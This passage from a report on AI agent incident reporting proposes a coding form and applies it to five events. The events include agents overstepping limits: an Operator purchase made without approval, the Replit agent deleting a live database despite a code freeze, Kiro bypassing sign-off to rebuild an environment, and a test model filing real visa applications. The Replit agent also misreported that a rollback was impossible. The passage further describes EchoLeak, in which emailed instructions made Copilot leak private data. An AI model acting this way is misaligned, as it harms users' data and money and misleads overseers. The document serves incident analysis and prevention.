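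Deadlines also affect what is on file at any moment. California's 24-hour deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, so an undiscovered incident has no deadline. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic detected July's false murder tip only in late September and told the police in early October. A file that stores only the report date would place this event in the wrong quarter, so the file needs separate dates for the event, its discovery and the report.

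These laws apply to developers of large models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object that New York's law selects models by the cost and computing power of their training, when an agent's danger depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. The law may not cover a small model with access to a bank account.

### Near misses and candid reports

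GovAI recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular agent, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they completed the repairs and shared the lessons with the rest of the industry.

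Including near misses would make the file much more useful, since a company could learn from another's blocked deletion before losing its own database. It would also raise the totals sharply in the first year, by an amount that depends on how a near miss is defined. Under the usual broad definition, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adopts, a single agent that runs into a permission check a thousand times a day could account for most of the reports. The US agencies' narrower definition would probably count fewer events. Under either definition, governments should publish separate totals for near misses and harmful events.

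Companies may have good reason to stay silent about failures. A candid report includes what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that this information could be as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next failure. Matias and Zhang likewise argue that New York's law gives some parties an incentive not to report.

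GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which limit the legal consequences of reporting in good faith. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* made a similar proposal earlier. A negligent company could use such a rule to keep evidence from the people it harmed by reporting the failure. A government could reduce that risk by protecting the company's written analysis but not its logs or the facts in them. American patient-safety law similarly protects hospitals' reports but not the patient's medical record.

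A safe harbour would probably raise the totals too. If it works, companies will report more, as the staff in Ohio did. A newspaper that compares the years before and after may then conclude that agents have become more dangerous.

### One defect, thousands of users

In *Investigating the incidence, nature, severity and potential causality of medication errors*, a study of Qatari hospitals, about a fifth of the reports were duplicates or didn't concern medication errors, and just over a third of the rest had enough detail to use. Duplicates distort counts of rare events most. If a user, a journalist and the company each report the same unauthorised purchase, an analyst who misses the match will count three cases, which is enough to meet the minimum for a signal.

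A model defect creates a different problem, because the repeated events are real. Suppose an update causes a shopping agent to skip its confirmation step for one day in March, and 3,000 people receive things they didn't approve. The company also has 50 unrelated unauthorised purchases in March and 50 in April.

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised purchases | 3,050 | 50 |
| Purchases unrelated to the update | 50 | 50 |
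| People affected by the update | 3,000 | 0 |

A chart of all purchases would show a 98% improvement in April, even though the company had only undone its own mistake. But counting the update as a single event would hide the harm to 3,000 people. The record should have one identifier for the defect and a separate entry for each person or purchase it affected, so that both can be counted. Analysts should also treat the 3,000 as one cluster when they calculate uncertainty, as the registry did with records from the same publisher, because many complaints about one bug provide very little evidence about anything else.

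A total for "Agent X" could mix several quite different systems, because a company may replace the agent's model several times a year and change its instructions or tools in between. Medicines seldom change like this; amlodipine is the same molecule every year. Coders need to record the exact version of the model, the scaffolding and the permissions, and even then each version may not run long enough to judge.

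Suppose the old version deleted files without permission twice in every 10,000 runs, and the new version has completed 10,000 runs without doing so. This does not establish that the new version is safer, because a version with the same failure rate as the old one would complete 10,000 runs without such a deletion about 14% of the time. The new version's true rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 10,000. Its first users may also give it harder or easier tasks than the old version received, which would affect the comparison.

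### Logs as a source of denominators

Hospitals divide error counts by doses or bed days. Companies that run agents can do better, because they can use their logs to count how often an agent had the chance to fail in a particular way. The resulting rate depends heavily on which chances they count, as an example with two invented agents shows.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised purchases | 30 | 10 |
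| Runs | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Purchases of any kind | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Unauthorised, per million runs | 30 | 100 |
| Unauthorised, per 1,000 purchases | 1.5 | 0.2 |

Agent B has more unauthorised purchases per run than Agent A only because it buys things more often. Its purchases are much less likely than Agent A's to be unauthorised. It is better to count unauthorised purchases per purchase, and deletions per command that can delete something.

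A denominator doesn't correct for unreported failures. If users report one unauthorised purchase in a hundred, dividing the reports by the number of purchases gives a rate that is a hundred times too low. To estimate how many failures go unreported, a company could draw 5,000 runs at random from its logs, have coders search them for failures, and then check how many of those failures anyone had reported. The Australian researchers did this with patient charts. If one run in 1,000 fails, the sample would contain about five failures, so the method suits common problems. For failures that occur once in a million runs, the company would need software that searches every log for specific signs, such as a deletion followed by an attempt to restore the file.

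Some logs don't exist, and others belong to someone else. Matias and Zhang note that when people run an open model, one that anyone can download, its developer struggles to observe what goes wrong. The company that supplies or hosts the agent may have the only record. Developers also delete some logs within weeks under their own retention rules. A company could still keep monthly counts of runs, payments and deletions for each version after it erases the text of the conversations. Those counts contain little private information, and nobody can later calculate failure rates without them.

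## What would a coding form for agent failures look like in use?

The illustrative form below combines medical coding practices with facts often found in an agent's logs. No company or regulator has adopted it, and nobody has tested it.

| Field | Allowed values | Deciding question | Medical practice it borrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Event | Deployed use; internal test; research demonstration. Plus an event number, a defect number, and dates of the event, discovery and report | Did this all happen in one run of the agent? | Case identifiers that link reports of one event |
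| 2. Reach | Stopped; completed; affected others; unknown | How far did the action get? | NCC MERP's line between categories B and C |
| 3. Harm | For each type (money, data, service, privacy, physical, psychological, other): the amount, who bore it, and a level of none, minor, serious, severe or unknown | What did anyone lose? | HAMEC's separate scale for actual harm |
| 4. Recoverability | Undone; partly undone; can't be undone; nothing to undo; unknown | Had anyone restored the loss by the coding date? | NCC MERP's temporary and permanent harm |
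| 5. Potential severity | None; minor; serious; severe | How bad would this action have been if nobody had caught it in time? | HAMEC's rule for intercepted errors |
| 6. What went wrong | Broke an explicit instruction; skipped a required approval; went beyond the task; disclosed information; failed to act; gave a false account; other | What was the first thing the agent did wrong? | Type of error in NCC MERP's taxonomy |
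| 7. Contributing factors | Yes, no or unknown for each: excessive permission; weak approval step; unclear instruction; unfiltered hostile text; faulty tool or test environment; no monitoring | Did this condition make the failure more likely? | Contributing factors in NCC MERP's taxonomy |
| 8. Trigger | Attacker; ordinary request; fault in a tool or environment; unknown | What set off the first wrong action? | EMA's separation of errors from deliberate acts |
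| 9. Preventability | Yes, no or unknown for the model developer, agent provider, tool provider and user. Each "yes" needs a named safeguard and its status at the time: standard, available or not yet known | Which safeguard would have stopped this, and who controlled it? | The Liverpool flow chart's use of published guidelines |
| 10. Evidence | Logs; account by someone involved; press report only. Plus whether anyone disputes it and whether missing evidence still exists | What did the coder read? | WHO-UMC's "conditional" and "unassessable" |
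| 11. System version | Model, scaffolding and permissions, or unknown | What exactly was running? | Product details in NCC MERP's taxonomy |
| 12. Codebook version | A number | Which rules did the coder follow? | MedDRA's version numbers |

Software would work out the harm level from the amount. As placeholders, "minor" could mean a loss of up to $1,000 or an outage of up to an hour, "severe" could mean a death or a loss that ruins someone, and "serious" could mean anything in between. More than one value in field 6 can fit the same act, so the coder takes the first on the list that fits and adds codes for anything the agent did wrong later.

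Coders should also be able to mark any answer as borderline, as Kumar and colleagues did in their registry. Among records in which an agent acted, 33% involved realised harm, and excluding the borderline records lowered this only to 32%. Recoding the borderline records in the most extreme ways possible gave a range of 27% to 42%.

### Five events

In the first event, Operator bought eggs for $31.43 through the grocery service Instacart after Fowler had asked it only to find cheap ones.

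In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him he couldn't roll the database back, but he tried and the rollback worked. Replit responded by separating its customers' development databases from their live ones.

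The Kiro outage happened in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. As Wang and colleagues retell it from press reports, AWS assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off AWS normally requires for changes to live systems. It decided to delete and rebuild the environment, and a service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours.

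Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, and in a public reply Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It argued that any developer tool could have caused the same problem, and said the interruption affected only one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending.

In EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot exploit mentioned earlier, an attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with other material and follows the instructions, putting private data into a web address in its answer. The employee's software automatically loads that address, which sends the data to the attacker. Researchers disclosed the flaw in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. Microsoft said no customers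 were affected.

The last event took place during testing at Anthropic. Hoefer recounts that a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in all. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports, citing a department official, that one arrived in May and 19 in August, that the department processed none of them, and that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic discovered the problem in late September and told the department in October.

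The table codes these events on the first ten fields. The public accounts don't give the exact model, scaffolding and permissions for any event, so field 11 is at least partly "unknown" throughout. The table shows only the "yes" answers under contributing factors.

| Field | Operator | Replit | Kiro | EchoLeak | Visa forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Deployed use; one event | Deployed use; one event | Deployed use; one event | Research demonstration; one event | Internal test; two events, 20 forms |
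| Reach | Completed | Completed | Affected others | Completed | Affected others |
| Harm | Money: $31.43, minor | Data: one live database, serious | Service: about 13 hours, serious | None | Service: none. Money (staff time): unknown |
| Recoverability | Unknown | Undone | Undone | Nothing to undo | Nothing to undo |
| Potential severity | Minor | Serious | Serious | Serious | Minor |
| What went wrong | Skipped a required approval | Broke an explicit instruction; later gave a false account | Skipped a required approval | Disclosed information | Went beyond the task |
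| Contributing factors | Weak approval step | Excessive permission | Excessive permission; weak approval step | Unfiltered hostile text | Faulty test environment; excessive permission |
| Trigger | Ordinary request | Ordinary request | Ordinary request | Attacker (played by researchers) | Fault in the test environment |
| Preventability | Agent provider: a payment lock that only the user can open | Agent provider: separate live and development databases | User (AWS): a sign-off that an agent can't inherit | Agent provider: no automatic loading of outside addresses | Model developer: no live web access during tests |
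| Evidence | User's account; company comment | User's account; company response | Press report, disputed by Amazon | Researchers' paper | Accounts by Anthropic and the State Department |

### Where careful coders would differ

At least six of these cells are open to argument. The rules below would settle them, though each has a cost.

| Cell | Defensible codes | Boundary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Operator: harm | $31.43, or only the part Fowler wouldn't willingly have paid | Record the full price of an unapproved purchase, and enter any refund under recoverability |
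| Replit: recoverability | "Can't be undone" or "undone" | Rely on an actual attempt to restore the data, never on the agent's own statement |
| Kiro: what went wrong | "Skipped a required approval", or no agent failure at all | Access is not authorisation. If a written rule required approval, acting without it is a failure, whatever the agent's access allowed |
| EchoLeak: harm | "None" or "unknown" | Enter "none" only if someone in a position to know has checked |
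| Visa forms: event | One, two or 20 events | Count one event per run. If nobody has published the number of runs, count one per reported month, and enter the number of actions separately |
| Visa forms: reach | "Completed" or "affected others" | An action affects others once it arrives in a system that neither the user nor the agent's operator controls. An ordinary paid order doesn't count |

The rule for the eggs slightly overstates Fowler's loss, since he got something for his money. But two coders can read the same amount off a receipt, while they would have to guess what the unwanted eggs are worth to him.

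Someone who coded the event that day from the Replit agent's mistaken account of its own actions would have recorded a permanent loss. Kumar and colleagues describe the event as real data loss, which is still correct for the period before the rollback. The harm field therefore keeps its entry after the recoverability field changes.

Kiro is the hardest of the five to code. A coder who accepted Amazon's explanation could argue that a person had given the agent too much access and that the agent merely used it. Another could point to the missing second sign-off. Separate fields resolve much of this dispute, because a coder can record "misconfigured access controls" as a contributing factor and "skipped a required approval" as what the agent did. The rule does require companies to write down their approval requirements, since a coder can't apply an unwritten custom.

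Coders could also disagree about Kiro's potential severity, because its inherited access might have allowed far worse than a 13-hour interruption to a spending tool. The codebook should require coders to grade the action the agent took, given the backups that existed at the time, and not everything its access would have permitted. Otherwise any small mistake by an agent with broad access would be scored "severe". Coders would still record the broad access under contributing factors.

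For EchoLeak, "none" is reasonable because Microsoft could know whether anyone had used the flaw against its customers, although the company also had an interest in the answer. The evidence field lets a sceptical analyst set such entries aside. EchoLeak should stay out of any total of harm in ordinary use because it was a demonstration. If criminals later used the same flaw, that would be a new event with the same defect number. Kumar and colleagues similarly separate a vulnerability from its later exploitation only when the later event has its own source and raises its own question about harm.

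The visa forms show why coders need a rule for counting events. Curi and colleagues report how many applications arrived but not how many test runs sent them. There could have been as few as two runs, if one run in August sent 19 applications, or as many as 20, if each sent one application. Anthropic could find the number from its logs.

Because an action counts as soon as it arrives, the false murder tip discussed earlier would be coded as affecting others, even though the police department's spam filter caught it. That label may sound too strong for a form that nobody processed, but under this rule a coder doesn't need to find out what happened inside another organisation. Ordinary orders are an exception because every purchase reaches a seller, and otherwise the eggs would count as affecting Instacart. The exception wouldn't cover another case that Wang and colleagues describe, in which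 an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't put them back.

The parties' own descriptions of an incident are a poor guide to any of these codes. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the visa case with others that had "minimal real-world impact". The White House's task force on advanced AI called the same group of incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. The word "fraudulent" implies an intention to deceive, which no field on the form records. Instead of using either description, coders would record that 20 forms were received and none were processed.

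The preventability cells need the most careful wording, because "an approval step" is too vague to act on. Wang and colleagues list several ways such a step can fail: the agent skips it, nobody has added it for the one operation that matters, the agent inherits the approver's authority, or people approve everything out of habit. Operator skipped its confirmation and Kiro inherited its approver's authority, and these failures need different repairs. Wang and colleagues also argue that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only a request that the agent weighs against others. Lemkin's repeated instructions fit that description, so "tell the agent not to" would be a weak entry in the Replit column. "Separate databases" would be a better entry because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

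Anthropic has since adopted the safeguard in the visa column. It has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The coder would still need to judge whether the safeguard was standard practice by May 2026.

### How to pilot the form

The rules above would settle how to code the five events, but those events helped to shape the rules, so this is only weak evidence that the rules would work on others. A pilot needs new events and coders who didn't write the form. Six coders would be enough to start with: two from a company that builds agents, two from a company that uses them, and two from an independent incident database. After practising on 20 events, they would all code the same 240 without conferring.

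Six coders make 15 pairs, three of colleagues and 12 of people from different organisations. If colleagues agree much more often than the other pairs, they are probably relying on shared habits that aren't in the codebook.

The figure of 240 is based on the precision a pilot needs. Suppose two coders each answer "yes" for 30% of events on a yes-or-no field, and their kappa is 0.70.

| Events coded | Approximate 95% confidence interval for kappa |
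|---|---|
| 50 | 0.48 to 0.92 |
| 139, as in Wang and colleagues' test | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| 240 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

With 50 events, the organisers couldn't tell a field with mediocre agreement from one with excellent agreement, but with 240 they could be fairly confident that agreement was at least 0.60, the bottom of Landis and Koch's "substantial" range.

Even 240 events drawn at random would contain few examples of the rarer codes. An answer that applies to 5% of events would come up about 12 times. A better sample would have 80 events that somebody stopped or that did no harm, 80 that did harm in ordinary use, and 80 from tests and demonstrations. Kappa depends on how common each answer is, though, so the results wouldn't carry over exactly to a company's usual mix of reports. The organisers should publish how often coders used each answer.

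Coding another 60 events could show whether poor agreement comes from the form or from reports with too little detail. Three coders, one from each organisation, would get the full log, and the other three would get only a summary like those in public databases. If the first three agreed with each other much more closely than the other three did, rewriting the form would be a waste of effort. At half an hour per event, all 300 events would take each coder about 150 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work.

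The organisers would publish the results for each field before the coders discussed anything. For each pair of coders, they would give the full table of answers and a kappa, weighted for the ordered fields. An average across the whole form would be of little use, because excellent agreement on the system version could hide poor agreement on preventability.

They should also decide in advance what to do with a field that fails, so that nobody can rescue a favourite afterwards. One possible procedure is:

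1. Keep the field if the median kappa for the 12 pairs from different organisations is at least 0.60.
2. If it is lower, find the two values that coders confused most often. Merge them if they would lead to the same repair, and otherwise rewrite the boundary rule.
3. Test the changed field on 120 new events, because coders who have discussed the old ones will tend to agree on them.
4. If kappa is still below 0.60, stop counting the field and keep it as free text.

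The test in step 2 resembles one that Wang and colleagues used while developing their failure modes. They merged two modes when the incidents involved the same breakdown seen from different positions. For example, they expanded "boundary violation" to include cases where users couldn't tell what an agent had access to.

The procedure needs two exceptions. Organisers shouldn't merge "severe" with a lower level, even if doing so improves kappa, because the form exists partly to find severe events. When a field gets the same answer for nearly every event, they should judge it by how often coders agree on the rarer answer.

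Reach and trigger will probably pass. Potential severity and preventability are the most likely to fail, given the medical results. Even if the "yes" and "no" answers for preventability prove unreliable, the named safeguards would be worth keeping as text, because an engineer can act on them one at a time.

### A short form or a detailed one

Twelve fields are a lot to fill in for someone who has just found that an agent emptied a folder. A short form could have only the event, reach, harm and a free-text account, with software filling in the dates and system version. People would be more likely to complete it, and it would capture the facts they are best placed to know.

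The detailed form takes much longer. If a company received 400 reports a month, the short form would take 33 hours at five minutes per report. The detailed form would take 267 hours at 40 minutes per report, and much of that time would be spent on trivial events.

The form may also be left mostly blank. Wang and colleagues considered recording approval requirements, background execution and the scope of each agent's actions, but incident reports documented these too inconsistently, so the team distinguished only two levels of autonomy. A detailed form therefore makes sense mainly for people who can read the logs.

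The company could use both forms. Everyone would fill in the short one, and trained coders would complete the detailed one for every event with serious actual or potential harm, plus a random tenth of the rest. If 40 of the 400 reports are serious, coders would complete 76 detailed forms, and the work would take about 84 hours in total. The random tenth is worth coding because it represents all the milder events. If coders found excessive permission in nine of those 36 events, the company could estimate that excessive permission contributed to about 90 of the 360 milder ones.

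The person filling in the short form may mistake a serious event for a near miss, and the event might then never get a second look. The random sample would show how often this happens, but it wouldn't catch every case. The short form should also trigger an order to keep the logs until a trained coder has opened the case.

### A new standard or a crosswalk

Companies already have several places to report. Curi and colleagues write that the White House now requires all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, though its statement specifies no penalties. Hoefer adds that the task force has put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting to federal officials, while the three agencies' voluntary guidance creates separate channels for incidents and near misses. State laws and the EU have their own requirements.

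A crosswalk, a table that maps one scheme's codes to another's, would let a company code an event once and translate it for each recipient. Work could start immediately, and no organisation would have to give up its own categories. A small part of a crosswalk might look like this.

| Entry on the form | Kumar and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | US agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: stopped | Usually harm not realised | Usually excluded | Near-miss, if a control incident was reasonably foreseeable |
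| Trigger: attacker | Attack in the wild, responsible disclosure or research demonstration | No equivalent | Not primarily a control incident |
| What went wrong: skipped a required approval | No single code | Boundary violation for Operator; overextension of delegated authority for Kiro | Control incident, if the action was significant |
| Recoverability: can't be undone | Too little information to analyse | No effective repair | No equivalent |

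Few of these matches are exact. The third row is the most awkward, because one code on the form corresponds to two of Wang and colleagues' failure modes, and software couldn't choose between them without more information. Translation also loses detail. "Harm not realised" covers both a blocked deletion and a laboratory demonstration, so a company that received only that code couldn't tell which had happened.

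Some schemes can't be mapped at all. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, scores each case for overreach and deception. It defines overreach as how far an agent *knowingly* exceeded its intended scope. The form doesn't record what an agent knew, so a coder would have to return to the original evidence to assign a score.

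Kumar and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when they mapped their registry to OWASP's list. Their rules used structured fields where possible, but sometimes relied on titles and notes for evidence missing from those fields. Of the 451 coded records, 175 got their codes from the rules alone, five needed a manual override, and 271 kept at least one code that a person had assigned earlier. Kumar and colleagues stored the reason for each mapping, as any crosswalk should, and they caution that coding every record doesn't show that the codes are right.

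A new standard would avoid translation between coding schemes, and MedDRA is a strong precedent from medicine. But MedDRA had an international body behind it and an organisation to maintain it. Without such backing, a standard for agent failures could easily become one more scheme to map. Fixing categories for cause and preventability would also be premature until someone has shown that coders from different organisations can use them consistently.

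It would be better to start with the facts that need little judgement. Companies and governments could agree now on how to record dates, system versions, amounts lost and how far an action got. For everything else, they could use crosswalks until a pilot shows which categories work.

They could also agree on a shared event number. In software security, the CVE list gives each publicly known vulnerability a permanent number, and a separate list, CWE, classifies types of weakness. Kumar and colleagues follow the same principle in their registry, where a record keeps its number even if its codes change. If Anthropic, the State Department and a public database all used the same number for the visa forms, they could disagree about every code and still know they were describing the same event.
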